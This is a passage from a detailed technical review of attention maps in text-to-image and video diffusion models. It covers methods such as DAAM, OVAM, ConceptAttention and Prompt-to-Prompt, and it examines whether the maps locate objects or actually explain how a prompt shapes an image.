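If the word names an object, its attention map usually shows roughly where the object is. The match is looser for adjectives and verbs, and it varies with the heads, layers and cut-off used to make the map. Newer methods locate objects more accurately by comparing other vectors inside the model instead of attention weights. But a map can outline an object well even when the word didn't help produce the object, so a good outline is weak evidence about why the model generated that image.

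### How accurate is DAAM?

DAAM makes a heat map for a prompt word by enlarging the word's grids of attention weights and adding them up across every head, layer and denoising step. This gives D(x, y) = Σ F(x, y), where each F is one enlarged grid. A cut-off at 40% of the map's maximum generally gave the best hard outline.

Tang and colleagues chose attention after ruling out two standard alternatives. Gradients would have required a separate backward pass for every pixel at every step. Making small changes to the input to see their effect did not work because the resulting images were very different. DAAM therefore involves no intervention, and its main test measures where a word appears in the image, not how much it influenced the image.

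The test of DAAM's attention maps used 200 images generated with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Half the prompts were ordinary photo captions, and half were captions with the nouns swapped to make unlikely scenes. Two annotators outlined the objects by hand. For the 80 kinds of object that standard segmentation models know, DAAM's average intersection over union (IoU) was 0.65 on ordinary captions and 0.61 on unlikely ones. If a map and an object cover equal areas, an IoU of 0.65 means that about 79% of each lies inside the other. Marking the whole image as the object would have scored about 0.20. Mask R-CNN, a model trained on hand-drawn outlines, scored 0.83 on ordinary captions and 0.76 on unlikely ones.

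It is easier to identify the part of an image that matches a noun than the part that matches other kinds of words. In a picture of people running, for example, it is unclear whether "running" covers only the knees and feet or also the swinging arms. Tang and colleagues therefore showed paid raters 2,800 words with their maps and asked how well the highlighting reflected each word. Raters scored maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good", and those for numbers and adverbs closer to "fair". These ratings measure plausibility, and Tang and colleagues claimed no more than that. They conceded that a map for "quickly" might fit "running" equally well.

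Tang and colleagues left out words that raters found too abstract, such as "the", but these words also have maps. DAAM outlines a region for every word because it sets the cut-off at a fraction of the maximum in that word's own map. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported that the outlines for punctuation marks and conjunctions covered 37% to 44% of the image on average, versus about 30% for nouns. A comma does not appear anywhere in the picture, so a highlighted region alone does not show that a word appears there.

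Maps of different words also overlap a good deal. The maps of two unrelated words from the same prompt had an average IoU of 0.48. About 78% of a noun's map lay inside the map of its adjective, but only 62% of the adjective's map lay inside the noun's, so adjective maps tended to spread beyond the objects the adjectives described. Overlap was also high for pairs of similar objects, such as a giraffe and a zebra, which models often fail to draw together.

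Subtracting one word's attention map from another's can show where an object appears more clearly than either map alone. For "a red apple on a wooden table", *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* shows the map for "apple" minus the map for "table", and the apple stands out as a positive region against the table.

### Maps for words outside the prompt

A word does not need to be in the prompt to have a map. Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called OVAM that works as follows:

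1. Generate an image from a prompt, such as "monkey with hat walking", and save the queries from every image position.
2. Put a second text, such as "mouth", through the text encoder and the model's own key matrices to get new keys.
3. Compute attention weights from the saved queries and the new keys, then add them up as DAAM does.

The resulting map highlights the monkey's mouth. If the second text is the same as the prompt, the map is identical to DAAM's. Researchers have since used OVAM to study how image generators depict groups of people.

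Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested OVAM on 600 simple images, made from prompts such as "A photograph of a bus", and on images made from 1,100 longer captions. OVAM scored an IoU of 0.70 on the simple images, compared with 0.66 for DAAM, and 0.58 on the others, compared with 0.48 for DAAM. Without later processing to sharpen the edges of the maps, OVAM's scores were the same as DAAM's.

The averages hide large differences between objects. On the longer captions, OVAM scored 0.85 for buses but only 0.20 for people. The researchers then replaced each object's name with a learned vector, which they adjusted until its map fitted a single hand-outlined image. This took less than a minute per object and raised the score for people to 0.61. The model therefore had more information about where people were than the map for the word "person" showed.

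Learned vectors also did better than the object's name on the simple images, where the name was in the prompt, scoring 0.825 compared with 0.704. Of the two, only the name had taken part in generating the images, so accuracy in this test is clearly different from faithfulness to how the model made the image.

### Choosing the heads

DAAM treats all heads alike, although they respond to different things. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) scored the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 34 visual concepts, such as animals, materials and geometric patterns. While the model generated 2,100 images, the researchers compared each head's queries with one sample word for each concept. At each step, the head's score rose by one point for the concept whose word drew the most attention. A head that often attended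 most to words like "dog" or "horse" therefore scored high for animals.

The researchers checked the heads' relevance scores by multiplying a head's weights for the prompt words by −2. This is a harsh change, because the head then subtracts a word's content instead of adding it. In one image, an object stopped looking like copper after they changed the 11 heads most relevant to materials. When they started with the least relevant heads, the copper stayed visible until they had changed 71. CLIP scores for other concepts showed the same pattern, so the ranking reflects something about what the heads contribute to the image.

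In 2026, Park and colleagues used these rankings to make the heat maps of 100 animal pictures discussed in the opening section. The table gives the average IoU at three cut-offs:

| Heads in the average | Cut-off at 30% of the maximum | Cut-off at 40% | Cut-off at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.626 |
| 20 most relevant | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.539 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.679 |
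| 40 most relevant | 0.767 | 0.741 | 0.632 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.465 |

The 30 most relevant heads beat the full set at every cut-off, but the advantage is fragile. At the 40% cut-off, using either 20 or 40 heads was worse than using all of them, and the researchers chose 30 by testing on the same 100 pictures. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is much larger and is better evidence that heads differ, but the test covers only one category of object.

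Selecting certain attention heads may be more useful for diagnosing a mistake than for outlining an object slightly more accurately. Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. When the map for "mouse" used all the heads, it highlighted both. The 30 heads most relevant to animals highlighted only the animal, and the 30 most relevant to electronics highlighted only the device. This suggests the model had linked one word to two objects, but it is a single example and does not explain why the model drew both.

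The 2024 study provides stronger evidence that these heads affect how a model interprets a word. Park and colleagues increased an ambiguous word's weights in heads relevant to the intended meaning and reduced them in heads relevant to the wrong one, which lowered the rate of misinterpretation from 63.0% to 15.9%.

### Comparing outputs instead of weights

OVAM relies on separate cross-attention, so it does not carry over directly to newer generators with joint attention. These models update the text vectors in every layer, and adding a word to the prompt to see its map would change the image. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, found a way around this for the image model Flux:

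1. **Choose some concepts.** The user lists words such as "cat", "grass" and "sky", and the text encoder turns each one into a vector.
2. **Let the concepts read the image.** In each layer, the concept tokens attend to the image tokens and to one another. The image and prompt tokens cannot attend to the concepts, so the picture stays the same.
3. **Update the concepts.** The rest of the layer processes the concept vectors with the same parameters that it uses for the prompt.
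4. **Compare outputs.** The method takes the dot product of each image token's attention output with each concept's attention output.
5. **Make the map.** A softmax turns these dot products into shares across the concepts, and the method averages the shares over the last ten of the 18 layers it can use.

The map measures how similar two tokens' attention outputs are. Despite the name, it is not an attention map in the sense used so far, because it does not measure how much either token attends to the other.

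Helbling and colleagues tested the method on real photographs, adding noise to them and passing them through Flux. The scores are average IoU:

| Method | Model | ImageNet photographs | Pascal photographs, one kind of object | Pascal photographs, several kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | SDXL | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Attention weights | Flux | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

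The same comparison using value vectors scored only 0.30 on the ImageNet photographs. The output vectors, which combine weights and values, therefore held more usable information about location than either did alone. This fits the earlier finding that attention weights leave out much of what a layer does. The weights may still accurately record attention that does not follow an object's outline.

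The baseline was also rather unfavourable to attention weights. Helbling and colleagues used the weights with which words attend to the image, but a word's content reaches the image through the opposite block, where image tokens attend to text. *Seg4Diff* (2025) used that block in Stable Diffusion 3 and found that the weights from one layer were enough to produce high-quality outlines. Some layers organise their queries and keys by meaning and others mainly by position, so averaging over many layers can blur a good map.

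*Seg4Diff* also tested whether such layers affect the image. Blurring the image-to-text weights in certain layers produced images that no longer matched their prompts, while blurring them in other layers changed little. The layers that mattered were the same ones that had seemed to align words with regions, so in this case a map that located objects well came from a layer that affected the image. But the paper also found that padding tokens, which only fill unused space in the prompt and name nothing in the image, can divide it into meaningful regions too.

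ConceptAttention also has a weakness, because its softmax makes the concepts compete for each patch. A patch showing a leg in motion could belong to both "leg" and "walking", but a larger share for one leaves less for the other. The map for a word therefore depends on which other words the user listed.

### Motion in video

For video generators, attention maps also need to show when something happens. Cole and Grierson (2025), in *Attention of a Kiss*, built a tool to extract cross-attention maps from the open video model Wan, partly as material for art. Jun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps*, tried to locate motion words such as "walking" in both space and time.

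For each head and frame, the method finds the point with the highest attention score for a word and ignores the other scores. It then measures how similar the attention output at every other point is to the output there. In a test on objects in videos, the point that best matched a word fell on the right object 95% of the time, although the rest of the map was often unclear. For motion words, the method uses only the five heads in each layer whose vectors differ most between frames, because motion makes frames differ. A moving camera or a change in lighting would presumably do so too.

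A motion such as "walking" has no agreed outline, so Jun and colleagues asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-pro, to grade the maps for 504 real videos on five criteria. On the larger of two CogVideoX models, the average grade out of 1 was 0.36 for attention weights, 0.45 for ConceptAttention and 0.62 for the new method. The new method was better at showing where a motion happened (0.68) than when (0.48). These grades are closer to plausibility ratings than to measurements. The published grades for ConceptAttention are identical on two different models, possibly because of a copying error.

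Across 343 videos, the average overlap (IoU) between the maps and the outlines of ordinary objects was 0.17 for attention weights, 0.25 for ConceptAttention and 0.29 for the new method. The best specialised segmentation models scored about 0.60. All three kinds of map are poor at tracing objects in video, even if their brightest points are usually in the right place.

### From location to explanation

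An IoU score measures how closely a map overlaps an object, but not whether the word used to make the map shaped the image or merely fits it. OVAM found the monkey's mouth with a word that the model had never received. ConceptAttention uses words that, by design, cannot affect the image. Its benchmark consists of photographs, which were not generated from a prompt, yet the method outlines a dog in a photograph just as it would outline a generated one.

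The map of a word that was in the prompt is more closely connected to the image. In a model with cross-attention, the weight sets how much of the word's value vector each position receives, so DAAM records part of the process that made the picture. But the map also depends on the picture, because the queries are computed from it. Once a monkey has begun to form, the positions it occupies will match "monkey" even if the starting noise or another word in the prompt produced it. A map from a late denoising step may therefore show where the word matches a monkey already in the picture, rather than where the word caused one to appear.

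Maps from early steps are less open to this objection. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that in Flux, compact and stable maps early in generation tend to precede well-drawn objects, while scattered maps tend to precede failures. The maps are therefore useful for predicting a bad image before the model finishes it. This is still only a correlation, since a favourable pattern in the starting noise could produce both the compact map and the good drawing. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* warns that viewers may mistake the paper's displays for proof of causation.

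Even if a word did determine where an object appeared, its map would not explain how the object looked. Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" in one new image and "wooden" in another, reusing all the cross-attention maps from the first image. The new word could therefore affect the picture only through the value vectors. "Metallic" turned the shed grey, and "wooden" turned it to wood.

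## Do attention maps show how a prompt shapes the image?

Attention maps show part of how a prompt shapes an image. When researchers reuse one image's maps while generating another, the second image keeps the first one's layout, so the attention weights affect the picture. But a word's meaning can also reach the image through tokens other than its own. With short prompts, most of the image-to-text attention in the image generator Qwen-Image goes to five tokens that are the same for every prompt.

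### Keeping the maps and changing the words

Changing one word of a prompt often produces a completely different picture, even from the same starting noise. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, kept the layout by reusing the cross-attention maps, the technique behind the rusty shovel example. They worked with Google's generator Imagen. To turn a lemon cake into a pumpkin cake, the method works as follows:

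1. Start two generations from the same noise, one with the prompt "lemon cake" and one with "pumpkin cake".
2. At each denoising step, save the cross-attention maps of the first generation, keeping every head separate.
3. In the second generation, replace the maps with the saved ones, but keep the value vectors of the new prompt.
4. After a chosen number of steps, stop replacing the maps.

Suppose the saved map for one image position has a weight of 0.7 on "lemon" and 0.3 on "cake". When the second generation reuses that map with "pumpkin" in place of "lemon", the position receives 0.7 times the value vector of "pumpkin" plus 0.3 times that of "cake", so pumpkin appears where lemon would have been. In the published example, the cake kept its shape and the lemons in the background became pumpkins. Without the saved maps, the same noise produced a cake with a different structure.

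Replacing the model's attention maps with saved ones is an intervention, since the prompt and the noise stay the same. The saved maps can even override the prompt. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" and used the saved maps at every step, the model still drew a bicycle. When they used the saved maps only in the early steps, the model could draw a car, because those steps settle most of the composition. They could also make a ball more or less fluffy by scaling the attention weights for "fluffy".

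These examples show that cross-attention maps can hold a layout fixed, but not that the word "lemon" determined the original layout. If the starting noise had made a cake on the left more likely, the saved maps would have carried that placement into the second image too.

The maps can also carry more than positions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, trained small classifiers to tell which of ten animals or ten colours a word named from that word's map. Average accuracy was 98% for "sheep" and 93% for "orange". An animal's outline might identify it, but cars of different colours can have the same outline. The classifiers could identify an orange car's colour 80% of the time even from the map for "car", though they identified a yellow car's colour only 16% of the time. The text encoder had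 presumably mixed the colour into the vector for "car".

Reusing the original image's cross-attention maps during an edit can bring back what the user wanted to change. When Liu and colleagues replaced these maps in every layer, a black car failed to turn coral and a dog only partly became a rabbit. They got better edits by leaving cross-attention alone and copying the self-attention maps in layers 4 to 14, which show how image positions attend to one another. Stable Diffusion therefore does not store an image's layout only in the cross-attention maps.

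### Removing a word

Researchers can also change the prompt and check whether the attention map predicted the effect. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023) did this with real photographs, which the model converted into noise and then regenerated with an altered prompt. It reports that changing a word sometimes had little visible effect, even though the word's DAAM heat map highlighted a related object. One likely reason is that the rest of the prompt already supplied the same information. Conditional mutual information, which measures how much a word adds to the rest of the prompt, correlated better with the size of the change than attention did.

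In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) removed one word at a time from Stable Diffusion prompts while keeping the starting noise fixed. They recorded cross-attention throughout denoising and gave each head a "spike score", which measures how much the distribution of the head's contributions across tokens changed. The scores differed between heads and layers, and the heads' specialisation varied over the denoising steps.

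A high spike score shows that a head responded to the word's removal, but it is weaker evidence that the head caused the image to change. Removing a word alters the text vectors of the words around it and soon alters the image, so a head's attention may shift only because it is processing a different image. To test whether the head caused the change, researchers could restore its original attention weights in the altered run and see how much of the original image returned.

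Even that test would leave out the content that the attention weights multiply. Bae, Jo and colleagues studied this content through the heads' output-value circuits in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They found that concepts occupied low-dimensional subspaces, so a few directions in a large vector space were enough to represent them.

### Layout in joint-attention models

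Prompt-to-Prompt requires a separate cross-attention map to copy. In a model with joint attention, text and image tokens share one softmax, so changing one block of the attention map also changes the others. *QK-Edit* (2026) reports poor results from applying the older editing methods directly to the generator FLUX.

Copying the whole grid causes a different problem. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) traced it to the text-to-text block. The copied block contains the old prompt's weights, but the model multiplies them by the new prompt's value vectors. If the third word is a noun in the old prompt and an adjective in the new one, the adjective receives the noun's weights.

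Shin and colleagues and *QK-Edit* both solve the problem by copying only the queries and keys of the image tokens, and only for the first 20% or 30% of the denoising steps. Shin and colleagues got nearly identical pictures when they copied just the image-to-image block. Much of the layout is therefore in this block, which has no words on either side and so doesn't appear in a heat map for a prompt word.

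### Template tokens in Qwen-Image

The image-to-text block must still bring in the subject of the picture. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li et al., July 2026) examines how this happens in Qwen-Image. This generator uses a chat model as its text encoder, so the software wraps every prompt in a chat template. The image model receives the prompt followed by five fixed tokens: a marker that closes the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "assistant" and another line break.

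Li and colleagues measured how the image tokens divided their attention to text between the prompt and these five tokens:

| Prompts | Average length in tokens | Share going to the template tokens | Attention per template token, compared with a prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, short English prompts | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 times |
| Qwen-Image-Bench, Chinese prompts | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 times |
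| DPG-Bench, long English prompts | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 times |

The 76% applies only to short prompts, because attention is spread over more tokens in a longer prompt. The attention per token was uneven in all three sets. Two other generators with chat-based encoders showed similar patterns on the short prompts. Template tokens received 92% of the attention to text in FLUX.2, which keeps 33 of them, and 67% in Krea-2-Turbo.

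These tokens contain very little information about the prompt when they leave the text encoder. Li and colleagues averaged their vectors over 100 prompts and substituted the average for the tokens' own vectors in 40 other prompts. The median similarity between the new pictures and the originals was 0.99, where 1 means identical. A few pictures changed drastically, showing the wrong object or the wrong number of objects. Stronger guidance, which makes the model follow the prompt more closely, corrected most of them.

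Li and colleagues argue that the template tokens become registers, which pick up the object's identity inside the image model and pass it on. The tokens' high attention and little content would normally suggest that they were idle attention sinks rather than registers.

### The route through the template tokens

To find out where the template tokens get this information, Li and colleagues blocked parts of their attention. They used a distilled version of Qwen-Image, trained to make a picture in two denoising steps instead of 50, and ran only one step. The prompt was "An apple". They blocked one kind of attention in the first block (the paper's term for a layer), then in the first two, and so on:

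- **From template tokens to prompt tokens.** The apple stayed largely intact, however many blocks were affected.
- **From template tokens to image tokens.** Blocking this in the first block alone had little effect, but the apple disappeared once the second block was included.

They infer a three-stage route. In the first block, the image tokens attend to the prompt and receive information about an apple. In the second block, the template tokens attend to the image tokens and receive that information from them. In later blocks, the image tokens attend to the template tokens. Attention from image to template tokens is close to zero in the first block and peaks around block 20 of 60, which fits this order.

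The second stage has the best support, because blocking it removed the object. The first stage is inferred from timing. The image tokens start as pure noise, so any information about apples that the template tokens take from them in the second block must have reached them in the first block. But this doesn't show that the image tokens stop using the prompt afterwards. Blocking their attention to the prompt from the second block onwards would test that directly.

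A standard heat map for "apple" averages attention over 60 blocks, so if the proposed route is right, the decisive first block would contribute only one-sixtieth of the map. The rest would show later attention to the word. A map of the template tokens would have no label connecting them to apples.

*QK-Edit* reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this route. In FLUX, zeroing the block in which text tokens attend to image tokens had a negligible effect on the picture, while zeroing the image-to-text block ruined it. The FLUX.1 model in that study has no chat template, so its prompt tokens may do what template tokens do in other models. The method may also matter, because if the researchers zeroed the scores before the softmax, they made the attention even instead of removing it, and the text tokens still received an average of the whole image.

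### Turning an apple into a banana

Li and colleagues then tested which heads carry the object's identity. They ran the same distilled model for one step on "An apple" and on "A banana". To transfer a head, they copied its queries, keys and values for all tokens from the banana run into the apple run. The model has 1,440 heads, 24 in each of its 60 blocks.

When copying started with the heads that attended most to the prompt, the picture drifted towards a portrait of a person, which the model draws when it has no prompt, and did not become a banana. Starting with the heads that attended least to the prompt turned the apple into a banana after about 18% of the heads had been copied. The same contrast appeared with other pairs of prompts, and in FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo.

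The effect also depended on the heads' depth. Of the first 270 heads in the successful order, 89 were in the first ten blocks, 96 in the middle forty, and 85 in the last ten. Copying only the early heads changed the fruit cleanly, copying only the late ones changed it with some distortion, and copying only the middle ones had almost no effect.

The experiment is good evidence that attention to the prompt is a poor guide to which heads determine the object, but weaker evidence for the role of the template tokens. A head that attends little to the prompt may attend to the template tokens, or it may attend to other parts of the image. Copying such a head also transfers the values of its image tokens, which come from a run that was already generating a banana.

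A follow-up experiment in the paper's appendix supports this objection. Li and colleagues copied the queries, keys and values of one group of tokens at a time. Copying from the template tokens disrupted the apple after only a fraction of the blocks, while copying from the prompt tokens made little difference until it covered nearly every block, and neither produced a banana. They conclude that the image tokens in particular also carry part of the object's identity.

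Using a single denoising step also limits the result. That step starts from pure noise, so the prompt is the only source of information about the object. In an ordinary run, every later step starts from a partly formed apple, and the template tokens could get the object's identity from the image without drawing on the prompt again. The attention pattern does not depend on the number of steps, since template tokens received 77% of the attention to text when the distilled model ran both of its steps.

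### Removing heads from the full model

Li and colleagues tested the full model by removing heads during the last 80% of the denoising steps. They scored the pictures on GenEval and with HPSv3, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer.

| Heads removed, out of 1,440 | GenEval | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| The 288 that attend most to the prompt | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| The 288 that attend most to the template tokens | 69.6 | 8.03 |
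| 288 at random | 51.3 | 4.86 |

Removing the heads that attend most to the prompt has little effect in these steps and reduces the computation in joint attention by 16%. Attention to the prompt is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter in these steps.

In the second comparison, the heads attending to template tokens do matter more, by about six points, as Li and colleagues infer. But removing heads at random did far more damage, probably because a random selection includes many heads that connect parts of the image to one another. Removing even a small share of those breaks the picture into unrelated patches. Removing the heads that attend most to template tokens therefore does less damage than removing typical heads, as one would expect if some of them are idle.

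The removal experiment also left the first fifth of the steps unchanged, and Li and colleagues describe those steps as the ones that determine the object's identity. Heads that attend to the prompt could be essential in those steps and useless later. The one-step experiment covers the start of generation, but only in a distilled model, so neither experiment shows how much these heads matter at the start of an ordinary run of the full model.

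### Why removing sinks did no harm in Stable Diffusion 3

Wu and Summa masked the most attended tokens in Stable Diffusion 3, and the images still matched their prompts just as well. Template tokens in Qwen-Image look like the same kind of token, but cutting them off from the image destroyed the apple. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

Wu and Summa stopped other tokens from attending to the sink, while Li and colleagues' masking stopped the template tokens from attending to the image. The template tokens therefore remained available but had the wrong content, which could do more damage than preventing other tokens from attending to them. Removing the heads that attend to template tokens is the closest match to Wu and Summa's experiment, and it had a moderate effect.

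The number of layers also differs. Wu and Summa masked at most three layers of Stable Diffusion 3, which has 24 according to Shin and colleagues. If a token's information is available in every layer, the image tokens can still receive it through at least 21 others. Timing is a less likely explanation, because masking the sinks only during the first fifth of denoising, when they were strongest, also left the match with the prompt unchanged.

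The sinks may also be different kinds of token. Stable Diffusion 3 has no chat template. Nearly all its sinks were text tokens, but Wu and Summa did not identify which ones, so they could be ordinary words, punctuation or padding.

*Padding Tone* (2025) suggests what padding might contribute. Its experiments on FLUX.1 kept some text tokens as they were and replaced the others, before every attention block and at every step, with padding from an empty prompt. CLIP then scored how well the images matched the prompt and how closely they resembled the original images:

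| Text tokens kept | Match with the prompt | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Prompt only | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Padding only | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.46 |

The prompt tokens alone produced an image that fully matched the prompt but lost some of the original image's details. The padding had picked up visual information during denoising. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cosy living room, the padding alone produced an image that had a cosy style but matched the rest of the description poorly.

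Wu and Summa similarly found that masking the top sink changed the image but not how well it matched the prompt. The match scores did not fall, whether they came from CLIP or from a separate model that answers questions about images. If the sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 hold visual detail and the prompt tokens hold the subject, removing a sink would change how the picture looks without changing what it shows.

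In Qwen-Image, the template tokens may hold more of the subject itself. The chat-based encoder could be the reason, but Li and colleagues do not explain why these tokens become registers. Running both interventions on both models, with the same scores and number of layers, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the methods.

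## Can attention maps explain how a model keeps two described objects apart?

Attention maps can partly explain how a model keeps two described objects apart, mainly in small models that researchers have analysed head by head. In larger models, the maps often show that the model has confused two objects but not where the confusion began, which may have been in the text encoder, before the image generator calculated any attention weights.

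Given the prompt "red square above and to the left of blue circle", the model must draw both shapes, give each its own colour and put them in the right places. It can't do this from the set of words alone, because "blue circle above and to the left of red square" contains the same words.

Models may leave out an object, attach a colour to the wrong one, or merge two objects into one. In *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024) counted these failures in Stable Diffusion 1.4 using 400 prompts that each named two animals. Both animals appeared in only 12% of the images. At least one was missing from 68%, and the remaining 20% contained a mixture, such as a creature with features of both. The model drew only the first-named animal in 46% of images and only the second in 20%. Reversing the order of the names reversed this bias.

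Later models do much better with two objects but still struggle with more. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) tested two models with joint attention on a modified version of GenEval. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.81 with two objects and 0.18 with six, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.82 and 0.24.

### Overlapping maps

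Tang and colleagues used DAAM to study prompts that named two objects. Half of their 1,000 prompts paired objects from the same category, such as a giraffe and a zebra, and half paired unrelated ones, such as a cake and a bus. Both objects appeared in 52% of the images for similar pairs and 61% for unrelated pairs. The two words' maps overlapped more for similar pairs, with an average IoU of 0.47, than for unrelated ones, with an average of 0.23.

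High overlap was also a good predictor of failure. When the IoU was 0.4 or less, 72% to 78% of images contained both objects, depending on the type of pair, compared with only 10% to 36% when it was 0.6 or more.

But the overlap may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. If the model has drawn only a giraffe, positions on the giraffe probably match "zebra" better than positions on the grass do, so both maps will cover the giraffe. This can't be the whole explanation, because similar pairs had more overlap even when the model drew both objects correctly.

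### Strengthening a neglected word

Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, introduced an influential way to bring back missing objects. They reasoned that an object can appear only if some part of the image attends strongly to its word. During the first half of the denoising steps, their method does the following:

1. Average the 16 by 16 cross-attention maps for each object word, leaving out the start token and rescaling the other weights.
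2. Smooth each map, so that a single bright cell doesn't count as an object, and find its highest value.
3. Choose the word whose highest value is lowest.
4. Change the latent slightly in the direction that would raise this value, then continue denoising.

The quantity that the method reduces is

L = maxₛ (1 − max Aₛ)

where Aₛ is the smoothed map for object word s. If the map for "cat" peaks at 0.7 and the map for "frog" at 0.2, the two terms are 0.3 and 0.8, so the change to the latent favours "frog".

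In a study with 65 people, Attend-and-Excite received 91% of the votes for best match on two-animal prompts, compared with 2% for unmodified Stable Diffusion. It also improved colours, although it strengthens attention only to the nouns. Chefer and colleagues suggest that the text encoder had already added "blue" to the vector for "cat" in "a blue cat", so restoring the cat also restored its colour. The method did not solve relations such as "riding on" or "beneath".

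This success shows that a latent in which every object word has a strong peak tends to become an image with all the objects, but not that weak attention caused the original omission. The method changes the latent and uses the attention map only to measure progress, so the new latent may contain the beginnings of a frog, which then attract attention to "frog". *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) reports that later methods still treat confusion between objects as a fault in how attention is directed.

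When the model drew a cat but no frog, the attention map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant areas. Chefer and colleagues called such maps "misleading and inaccurate" as explanations, and considered the maps faithful once the frog appeared in the right place. But the first map may have accurately shown which parts of the image attended to the word "frog". It misleads only a viewer who takes it to show where a frog is.

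### Mixing in the text encoder

Chen and colleagues traced part of the problem to Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, which processes a prompt from left to right. In "a cat and a dog", the vector for "dog" therefore contains information about the cat, but not vice versa. Similar text vectors produce similar keys and therefore similar attention maps, so the overlap in the maps may accurately reflect mixing that had already happened in the text encoder.

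To test this explanation, they replaced the second animal's vector with one from a prompt that named only that animal. The model had drawn the first animal alone 2.3 times as often as the second alone, and the replacement lowered this ratio to 1.45. Mixing therefore seems to cause part of the bias towards the first animal. But it is a poor explanation for missing animals in general, because the share of images with both animals fell from 12% to 7%.

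The model also gets information about the animals from tokens other than the prompt's words. When Chen and colleagues masked the vectors for all the words, leaving only the start, end and padding tokens, 96% of images still contained at least one of the animals or a mixture of them. The maps for "cat" and "dog" would not show the information that comes from these other tokens.

Other encoders seem to keep objects more separate. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, studied FLUX.1-schnell, whose main text encoder is T5, a pretrained language model. They encoded a whole prompt, kept the vectors for one word or phrase, and replaced the rest with padding before generating an image. When they kept only "dog" from "a green dog", the model drew a dog with no sign of green. Across 15,950 pairs of items, information from one item appeared in the image of the other 11% of the time.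 This figure counts only information that a vision-language model recognised in the image, so it probably misses fainter traces.

In some of these cases, another word in the phrase changed a word's meaning. For "a pool by a table", an image generated from the vector for "pool" alone showed a pool table. A heat map for "pool" could outline that table perfectly without showing that "table" had changed what "pool" meant.

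The best fix may also depend on the text encoder. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) reports that guiding attention tended to help more with colours and other attributes in Stable Diffusion, while adding placement instructions to the prompt helped more in Sana. The added instructions improved colour in Stable Diffusion only about a third as much as in Sana. The paper suggests that Sana's encoder, the language model Gemma, can represent such instructions better than CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion. If so, attention guidance may work well in Stable Diffusion partly because it compensates for a weak encoder.

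### Two mechanisms for the same task

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) examined how models succeed at the task. They trained small image generators from scratch on 10,000 simple pictures of two shapes, one red and one blue, with captions such as "red square is to the lower left of blue triangle". The models shared a basic design with separate cross-attention but used different text encoders.

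One encoder gave each token a fixed random vector plus a marker for its position in the sentence, so no token's vector contained information about any other token. Without the position markers, a model could not distinguish "red square above blue circle" from "blue circle above red square", and its relation accuracy was only 21%.

To find the important heads, Wang and colleagues sorted more than 10 million attention maps by category, such as attention from the first object's part of the image to the relation words. They averaged the maps over denoising steps but kept the heads separate. In the model with random vectors, two heads stood out:

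- **The relation head** connects relation words to positions in the image. For "above", its attention is strongest at the top and fades towards the bottom. It is active from the first step, when the image is still noise, and marks where the first object should go.
- **The shape head** becomes active later. The marked positions attend to the first object's shape word, such as "square", and receive the information needed to draw it.

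Removing the relation head's attention to the relation words cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. Removing the shape head's attention to the shape words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Removing other heads had little effect. Wang and colleagues also added the relation head's output to the shape head's input, which was enough to make the marked positions attend to "square". The maps of these two heads are therefore a good guide to what the heads do, although the modest drop in shape accuracy suggests that the model also gets information about shape in other ways.

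The same search found no clear relation head in the model with a T5 encoder. Hiding the relation words from this model had little effect. Hiding the first shape word reduced relation accuracy by 15%, and hiding the second reduced shape, colour-matching and relation accuracy by 50%. T5 had mixed the relation into the vectors for the shapes, and the image generator got its information about both the second object and the relation mainly from the second shape word.

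Wang and colleagues confirmed this by editing that word's vector. In "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they subtracted the part of the vector for "square" that represented "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects changed position but kept their shapes and colours. A heat map labelled "square" would therefore show attention to a token that also carried "lower left", and the map for the relation words would not show the main source of the relation.

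### One extra word

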